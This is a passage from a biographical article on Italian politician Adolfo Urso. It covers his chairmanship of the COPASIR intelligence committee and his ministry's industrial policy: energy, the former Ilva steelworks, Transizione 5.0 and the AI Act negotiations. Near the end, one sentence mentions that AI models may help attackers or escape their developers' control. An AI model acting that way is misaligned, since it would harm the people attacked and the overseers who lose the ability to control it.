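| April 2022 | Energy security after the invasion of Ukraine | Arrigoni, Dieni |
| 7 July 2022 | Aerospace | Fazzone, Cattoi |
| Summer 2022 | European defence and intelligence cooperation | Borghi |
| 19 August 2022 | Activity since February 2022 | Urso |

Members of other parties drafted all the reports on single subjects, and the committee approved them unanimously. These reports are therefore poor evidence of Urso's personal views, though as chair he had a large influence on which subjects the committee examined. The two activity reports, for which he was rapporteur, reflect his own work more closely.

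The energy inquiry heard fifteen witnesses in the last three months of 2021, including the heads of the intelligence agencies and of the energy companies Eni and Edison. Copasir's *Relazione sulla sicurezza energetica nell’attuale fase di transizione ecologica* (2022) noted that Italy had depended on foreign countries for 73.4 per cent of its energy in 2020. Gas supplied 40.6 per cent of the total and generated about half the electricity. The committee named Russia when it warned, six weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, that exporters could use gas as a weapon.

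The committee recommended a national energy security plan with a wider choice of suppliers. It also wanted the central government to be able to overrule local opposition to renewable plants. Italy had opened its hydroelectric concessions to foreign bidders while other European countries shielded theirs, and the committee proposed extending the existing concessions until the rules were the same for everyone. It suggested import duties on goods produced without meeting environmental standards.

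After the invasion, the committee returned to the subject and traced Italy's reliance on Russian gas to decisions by successive governments since Vladimir Putin came to power. It said those governments had underestimated the danger. Urso had been deputy minister in some of them, although his brief was trade. The committee asked for a temporary EU ceiling on the price that companies paid for gas. Shipping Italy's *Copasir* (2022) reported that it also proposed a gas pipeline from Barcelona to Livorno and an Africa policy to protect Italian energy projects there.

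Copasir's *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal 10 febbraio 2022 al 19 agosto 2022* (2022) credited the government with following part of the committee's January advice by supporting the energy sector and planning to diversify supplies. The war probably explains the government's haste better than that advice does. Urso later told Il Gazzettino that he had warned about energy dependence in the annual report, fifteen days before the war. The dates fit, and the January text supports his general claim, but its rapporteur was Federica Dieni of the Five Star Movement.

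Copasir's annual report, *Relazione sull’attività svolta dal 1° gennaio 2021 al 9 febbraio 2022* (2022), has a chapter on the idea that national security is increasingly a matter of economic intelligence, which means gathering and protecting information that helps a country's companies and defends its industry. The committee argued that foreign competitors often had help from their own intelligence services and that Italian strategic companies should too. The report also covers steel, cars, batteries, semiconductors and a telecommunications network under public control, several of which became Urso's responsibility as minister later that year.

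In the August report, Urso defended the committee's work on industrial policy, arguing that checking whether the services behave properly is crucial but not enough, because national security now includes the economy, science and industry. The committee also continued its usual oversight. Its annual report covers secret funds, wiretaps and meetings between politicians and intelligence staff, on which the government's security delegate had issued a directive. But a committee that wants the services to do more for Italian companies has an interest in the services' growth, and may judge them less strictly as a result.

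The committee complained in its annual report that Parliament had never debated any of the previous ones. Parliament did debate this one, and the Camera dei deputati took it up in a resolution. Two bills on radicalisation included some of the committee's suggestions, among them a new offence of possessing instructions for terrorist attacks, but Parliament was dissolved before passing them. The committee also found only marginal progress on secret contracts, because too few prosecutors were submitting their contracts for wiretapping equipment to the Court of Auditors.

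Copasir's *Relazione sul dominio aerospaziale quale nuova frontiera della competizione geopolitica* (2022) raised concerns about both Russia and China. It ranked Italy's space industry third in Europe and sixth in the world, with the rare ability to cover everything from launchers to satellites. But Italian launchers used some Ukrainian propulsion systems, and the war had stopped deliveries. Private companies were also offering newer technology at lower prices. The committee's main example of Chinese methods was Alpi Aviation, an Italian maker of military drones sold in 2018 to a Hong Kong company that the committee traced to Chinese state firms. The government had already used the golden power to cancel the sale. The committee wanted the government to use that power as effectively as possible and to invest, through the state-controlled lender Cassa depositi e prestiti, in grouping small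 suppliers around larger companies.

The government created a national cyber security agency in June 2021, just as Urso took over the committee. The committee examined the decree and later questioned the agency's director about attacks. In March 2022 it also opened an inquiry into foreign disinformation, but the early election kept it from finishing, so Urso put the findings in the August report. According to ANSA's *Copasir, ritardo contrasto disinformazione e ingerenze* (2022), the committee saw "a clear deficit and delay" in Italy's defences compared with other countries and did not rule out new laws.

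The committee's most concrete success came in September, when amendments to a government aid decree gave the prime minister new powers to respond to cyber attacks, changed the rules for the foreign intelligence agency's operations and kept a provisional COPASIR at work between parliaments. Urso recalled in Fratelli d'Italia's *Dl Aiuti, Urso* that the services had gone four months without parliamentary oversight after the 2018 election.

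### Kyiv and Washington

Urso went to Washington twice in 2022. The first visit, from 12 to 16 June, was official. The Italian embassy's *Productive COPASIR visit to Washington* lists six members from different parties, who met the intelligence committees of Congress and officials at the Pentagon and the White House. They also discussed with the State Department how Russian disinformation, which aims at quick results by exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, differs from China's longer effort to gain economic and scientific supremacy.

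By then the disinformation inquiry had caused a row in Italy, set off by press articles, over supposed intelligence files on public figures. At the end of the visit Urso said the committee had certified that there was "no proscription list" and no intelligence activity against Italian citizens, members of Parliament or journalists, according to La Voce di New York's *Il Copasir a Washington per continuare la guerra alle fake news* (2022). But he insisted that a Russian-style "disinformation machine" was at work in Italy.

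Urso made his second trip in September, two weeks before the general election, visiting Kyiv, Warsaw and Washington. Il Gazzettino called him Meloni's ambassador, and Decode39 described FdI officials as emissaries of a government that did not yet exist. FdI led the polls, but some foreign observers worried about its allies because Salvini was questioning the sanctions on Russia and Berlusconi had old ties to Putin.

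In Kyiv, Urso met Andriy Yermak, President Zelensky's chief of staff, and the foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. He told them that Italy would keep its commitments during the transition "and even more with the new government". When asked about Salvini, he said that the coalition's common programme included the sanctions on Russia, and that Europe and the United States should compensate the countries the sanctions hurt most. Meloni's government did continue to send military aid to Ukraine.

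In Washington, Urso planned to see members of Congress, research institutes and business groups. He told reporters that Americans saw Meloni as fully reliable. His evidence included a note from Kurt Volker, a former US ambassador to NATO, expressing confidence in FdI's role (La Voce di New York, *Urso a Washington*, 2022), though one former official's note is weak support for that claim.

At the same press meeting, Urso spoke as chair of COPASIR about a new US intelligence report that Russia had secretly given more than $300 million to parties and politicians in at least two dozen countries. He said Italy was not among them for now, "but things can always change", according to ANSA's *Urso, fondi russi non c'è Italia ma cose possono cambiare* (2022). He called a committee meeting for that Friday and promised to press the Americans to inform the Italian government. He then defended Meloni,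 according to L'Unione Sarda's *Russian funds, "Italy not involved for now"*.

Urso spoke for both FdI and COPASIR without keeping the two roles apart. He could give assurances about the next government only on behalf of FdI, since COPASIR had no authority to give them and most of its members belonged to rival parties. His remarks on Russian money drew on his position as chair, but he made them in the middle of a campaign in which he was a candidate and any new name could have damaged a competitor or an ally. He had good reason to ask Washington for information, but another member of the committee could have spoken to the press about it.

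On 25 September Urso won re-election to the Senate in the Veneto. His term as chair ended on 12 October, and ten days later he joined Meloni's government.

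## Minister since October 2022: industrial policy and artificial intelligence

Urso took office on 22 October 2022 as minister of economic development in Giorgia Meloni's first government, which soon renamed his ministry the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy (MIMIT). It had already lost foreign trade, Urso's old brief, which Giuseppe Conte's second government moved to the Foreign Ministry in 2019, and energy, which Mario Draghi moved to the environment ministry in 2021. The ministry kept responsibility for business incentives, talks on company crises, patents, telecommunications and monitoring consumer prices. Urso also appoints the commissioners who run large insolvent companies.

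On 21 November 2022 Meloni also made Urso responsible for coordinating space and aerospace policy, according to his MISE biography. The main result is a 2025 law on private space activity, which requires operators to obtain a state authorisation and insure against damage. Opposition parties called the law a favour to Elon Musk's Starlink because it also provides for a national reserve of satellite capacity, but Urso replied that it favoured no company.

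### His case for an active state

Urso thinks the state should protect industries that the country cannot safely lose and help others invest. Oil refining is one of his preferred examples. In il Giornale's *Adolfo Urso* (2026), an interview from October, he called it "madness" to have encouraged European refineries to close. He said the government had rescued the Isab refinery at Priolo in Sicily and used its golden power to protect the refineries of IP and Saras. He also wants Brussels to neutralise the "infernal mechanism" of the EU's emissions trading system, which requires industrial plants to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit.

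As evidence that the approach works, he cites the ministry's crisis talks, in which companies, unions and officials try to prevent closures. The ministry announced in August 2026 that active cases had fallen from 55 to 37 since the start of the legislature, and the number of workers at risk from 70,000 to just under 30,000. Settled disputes that the ministry still monitors rose from 33 to 46, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mimit*, an agency report on the announcement, so the combined total fell only from 88 to 83. The fall in workers at risk is still large, but a dispute can end in redundancies or a rescue, and these totals don't separate the two.

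His opponents preferred to cite industrial output, which fell year on year for 26 months in a row, from February 2023 to March 2025, according to Istat, the national statistics office. Urso blamed Germany's slump, energy prices and EU climate rules for cars. He has a point, since German industry did shrink in those years and many factories in northern Italy supply it. But if conditions abroad explain the fall, they probably explain part of any recovery too.

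### Transizione 5.0

Transizione 5.0, the largest incentive of his term, began badly. Launched in 2024 with 6.3 billion euros from the EU's recovery fund, it gave companies a tax credit for digital equipment that also saved energy. To qualify, an investment had to cut the energy use of a whole plant by at least 3 per cent, or that of a single process by at least 5 per cent, and an independent expert had to certify the saving before and after the investment.

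Companies were slow to apply. Confindustria, the main employers' federation, complained that the procedure was too complicated and that environmental conditions excluded many energy-intensive firms. Urso replied that the conditions came with the European money, and the government loosened some of them for 2025. In autumn 2025 it cut the fund to 2.5 billion euros to avoid losing the rest. By then applications had picked up. The smaller fund ran out in early November, companies joined a waiting list, and the government stopped accepting applications on 27 November, more than a month early. Brussels was partly responsible for the delay but not for the abrupt end, which hurt firms that had planned around the published deadline.

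The new plan, which started in 2026, has no energy-saving test and works through extra depreciation, which lets a company deduct more from its taxable income than it paid. The extra deduction is 180 per cent on the first 2.5 million euros of investment, so a machine costing 100,000 euros produces deductions of 280,000 over the years. At the 24 per cent corporate tax rate, the additional 180,000 saves the company 43,200 euros. The old credit started at 35 per cent, but a firm could set it against other taxes and social contributions. Extra depreciation is worth little to a company without taxable profits.

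Demand seems to be much stronger this time. In a message to the rubber and plastics industry on 20 November 2026, reported in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Industria*, Urso cited more than 36,000 applications in a few months for investments of over 9.5 billion euros. The average is about 264,000 euros per application, so the plan appears to reach ordinary small and medium-sized firms. The 9.5 billion is not comparable with the first scheme's 6.3 billion, because it is the amount companies intend to spend, while the 6.3 billion was the amount of tax the state was willing to give up. The total also does not show how much of this equipment companies would have bought anyway. But the number of applications is good evidence against the complaint about red tape.

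### The former Ilva

The steelworks at Taranto in Apulia, still known by its old name, Ilva, has been a harder problem for Urso. It is the only plant in Italy that makes steel from iron ore. Magistrates seized its most polluting section in 2012 because of the damage to local people's health. Later governments tried putting the plant under commissioners, selling it to the multinational ArcelorMittal, and then running it as a joint venture with the company. In February 2024 Urso ended the joint venture's control by putting the operating company, Acciaierie d'Italia, under commissioners, who were to restart production and find a buyer.

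They managed neither. The plant made about two million tonnes in 2024, a third of what its permit allowed. In May 2025, during negotiations to sell the plant to Baku Steel of Azerbaijan, one of the blast furnaces caught fire and prosecutors seized it. Urso told the Chamber that the prosecutors had authorised maintenance too late to save the furnace, but the prosecutors disputed this. The government then opened a second tender.

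Meanwhile, residents of Taranto had sued in Milan to stop the "hot area", the coke ovens and blast furnaces that turn ore and coal into liquid metal. In the summer of 2026 the Milan appeal court gave the company 90 days to shut it down. Urso acknowledged at a public event in August that the plants "must be closed by 28 October" (Cifarelli, 2026, *La Piazza 2026, Urso su ex Ilva, ZES e caro carburanti*). The government nonetheless issued a decree that let the commissioners keep the furnaces warm until the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, had ruled, or until 15 December at the latest.

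The Court of Cassation rejected every appeal on 29 October. Its joint civil sections, which decide the court's most important cases, ruled after a hearing on 20 October, according to Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva, Cassazione rigetta ricorso* (2026). The judges found that the lower court had properly established "serious and relevant" dangers and had respected proportionality, according to Pace's *Ex Ilva, la Cassazione conferma lo stop all'area a caldo* (2026). They also referred to a recent EU directive with stricter limits on fine particles.

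Ferdinando Uliano, who leads the metalworkers' union Fim, had hoped for a less drastic order that left time to replace the blast furnaces. In Teleborsa's *Ex Ilva, Cassazione conferma stop* (2026), he put the responsibility on the government. He wanted it to build electric furnaces as fast as possible, along with a plant that uses gas instead of coke to make direct reduced iron from ore. He also said the government's decree only partly covered income support for the workers.

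A week later Urso called Ilva "a difficult battle" and said that Taranto had to adopt the green technology of the other Italian steelworks. He added in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ex Ilva* that Italy had made more steel in 2025 and again in 2026 despite the crisis. The increase is somewhat reassuring for the industry but does little for Taranto, because the other works mostly melt scrap in electric furnaces. Their growth doesn't replace the jobs at Taranto or Italy's only source of steel from ore.

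The search for a buyer also nearly failed. il Giornale's *Ex Ilva, scaduti i termini. Ultima chance per Jindal* (2026) reported that nobody had made an offer by 10 p.m. on 8 November, the day of the deadline. The investment firm Flacks and a group of Italian steelmakers had withdrawn. But by 11 November the commissioners had two bids, from the Indian group Jindal and the Italian steelmaker Arvedi. il Giornale's *Ilva, acciaio e lavoro. Arvedi supera Jindal* (2026) put Arvedi ahead on steel and jobs, while talks on lay-off pay ended without agreement.

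Jindal then improved its bid. Asked about it on 26 November, Urso said the decision belonged to the commissioners "and only to them", and that bidders could raise their offers until the end, unlike in the tender that ArcelorMittal had "unfortunately" won (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ex Ilva*). A minister is right to keep quiet during a live tender, but Urso appointed the commissioners and by law must authorise a sale.

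Urso inherited the pollution and could not overrule the courts. He was also trying to sell a plant that several previous governments had failed to fix. Still, residents had filed the Milan case in 2021, so the risk of a shutdown was foreseeable, and after four years of his ministry Taranto had no electric furnace ready to take over.

### Who decides on AI

Urso's powers over artificial intelligence are mostly financial, consisting of incentives for companies that adopt it and public investment in start-ups. Alessio Butti, undersecretary in the prime minister's office, is responsible for the digital transition and the national AI strategy. Butti attended when a committee met in June 2026 to begin updating the strategy, and only one of its thirteen members came from Urso's ministry, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo*. The others included officials from the defence and university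 ministries, several professors and the theologian Paolo Benanti.

Italy's AI law, Law 132 of September 2025, keeps this division. It gives responsibility for applying the EU's rules to the national cybersecurity agency and the agency for digital Italy, which both answer to the prime minister's office. It also makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by one to five years in prison. Urso's ministry is involved mainly through a provision for up to a billion euros of public venture capital for companies in AI, cybersecurity and related fields. On 4 August 2026, the cabinet gave final approval to a legislative decree adapting Italian rules, with 100 million euros to train teachers, according to Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026).

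### Foundation models and the AI Act

Urso had his greatest influence on AI rules in the autumn of 2023, when EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. The hardest question was how to handle foundation models, which are large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that are trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. On 30 October he met the French and German economy ministers, Bruno Le Maire and Robert Habeck, in Rome, and they called for innovation-friendly rules with little bureaucracy.

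In November the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, although the EU could introduce them later if companies broke the codes. The governments argued mainly that the risks lie in how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications, such as a system for sorting job candidates, rather than the underlying technology.

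Urso's reason was competitiveness. He still gave it in June 2026, when he told a conference at his ministry that the government had worked from the start to give Europe the tools to close its "competitive gap". Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* quotes his recollection that the three countries had met in the same room in 2024 to steer the Commission towards the AI regulation. The meeting was in fact in 2023, but the Commission had already proposed the regulation in 2021. The three governments wanted to make one part of it less binding.

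Members of the European Parliament objected strongly, among them Brando Benifei, an Italian Democrat who was one of its two lead negotiators. They considered codes without penalties too weak for the most powerful models. Another objection was that a law regulating only applications would place the duties on small companies that could not prevent the harm. A flaw in a foundation model can pass into every product built on it, and a small company that builds such a product has neither the training data nor the means to correct the model.

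The second objection is especially strong for Italy. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with the Americans and would have had to comply with binding rules. Italy had far fewer developers and many small firms that would be customers. Duties on model makers would mostly protect those firms. Urso could reply that burdensome rules would keep Europe, including Italy, from ever having its own model makers, but in 2023 the benefit of lighter rules was speculative.

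The three governments lost on the main point. The Act that all member states, including Italy, approved in 2024 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 computing operations in training, must also test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies can still use codes to show that they comply.

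The EU has since postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. According to Libero 24x7's *AI Act*, these duties now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is built into products. The Act as a whole has not been paused, and a lawyer interviewed in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ai Act, cosa slitta e cosa cambia davvero per aziende e startup* (2026) said the delay did not change the responsibilities. Urso doesn't seem to have campaigned publicly for this delay, though it fits what he wanted in 2023.

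### The G7 meeting of March 2024

Italy chaired the G7 in 2024, and the group's industry, technology and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March. Urso led the industry side and Butti the digital side. The ministers' joint declaration committed their governments to a report on what helps and hinders companies, especially small ones, in adopting AI, and to a toolkit for using AI in public administration. They also set up a contact group on semiconductors.

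The ministers supported the Hiroshima process on the safety of advanced systems, which had begun the year before under Japan's presidency. The process had produced a voluntary code of conduct under which developers should identify and reduce risks before and after they release a model. The ministers wanted a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later developed. Because none of this was binding, the declaration was closer to the November 2023 paper than to the AI Act, but the G7 normally works this way, so the declaration is weak evidence of Urso's own preferences.

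### Competitiveness first

Most of what Urso says about AI concerns Italy's lag in using it. At an industry award in June 2026, he admitted that companies' adoption of AI was "still below the European average" and that there was "a long way to go" (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Innovazione* (2026)). According to official statistics, 16.4 per cent of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, against 20 per cent in the EU. Italy was catching up, as he also said, having doubled its share in a year.

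He has said much less about risks, and what he has said is mainly about work. In August 2026 he warned that humanoid robots were already replacing workers in China and would do so elsewhere. He wanted Italy to build its own to avoid an "invasion" of Chinese ones, and he proposed talks with companies and unions on using them to benefit workers and the welfare system. In Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* he also cites the Pope's first encyclical on keeping the human person at the centre. He usually describes the purpose of AI rules in similar terms, as putting "man at the centre", but he rarely explains what that would require of a developer. He has said very little in public about the dangers that the AI Act's systemic-risk rules address, such as models that help attackers or escape their developers' control. This is partly because Butti and the cybersecurity agency handle those questions, but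 his silence is still noticeable because he used to chair COPASIR, which examined cyber attacks and disinformation under him.

In the autumn of 2026 Urso visited AI4I, a public institute in Turin that develops AI for industry and has 14 research and engineering units (Minniti, 2026, *Il ministro Urso a Torino per l'IA*). He promised a voucher to help small and medium-sized firms use AI and said that Transizione 5.0 would cover cloud services, which let firms rent computing power and software over the internet. A few days later he said he would have liked to include the cloud from the start, but that it was "not only one ministry's decision" (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Manovra*).

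These measures were originally to come with a separate "business decree". At a gathering in Rimini, Urso announced the decree for October, and Secolo d'Italia's *Urso al Meeting di Rimini rilancia* (2026) gave investment in AI as one of the decree's two purposes. At the end of September he was still preparing to take it to the cabinet "in the coming weeks", according to Libero 24x7's *Dl Imprese*. When il Giornale asked him on 25 October whether the decree would end up in the budget, he listed the budget's measures, including AI and cloud, but didn't mention the decree.

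The cabinet approved the 2027 budget bill three days later (Petroni, 2026, *Manovra, tetto al gas e riforma dell'artigianato*). There is no sign that the cabinet had adopted the decree by early December, and the budget seems to have absorbed at least part of it. In his November message to the rubber and plastics industry, Urso said the bill contained a three-year tax credit for cloud subscriptions, but he did not mention the AI voucher. Parliament has until the end of December to pass the bill. Urso was still minister on 26 November, when reporters questioned him about Ilva at a Fratelli d'Italia event on what the budget would do for business.
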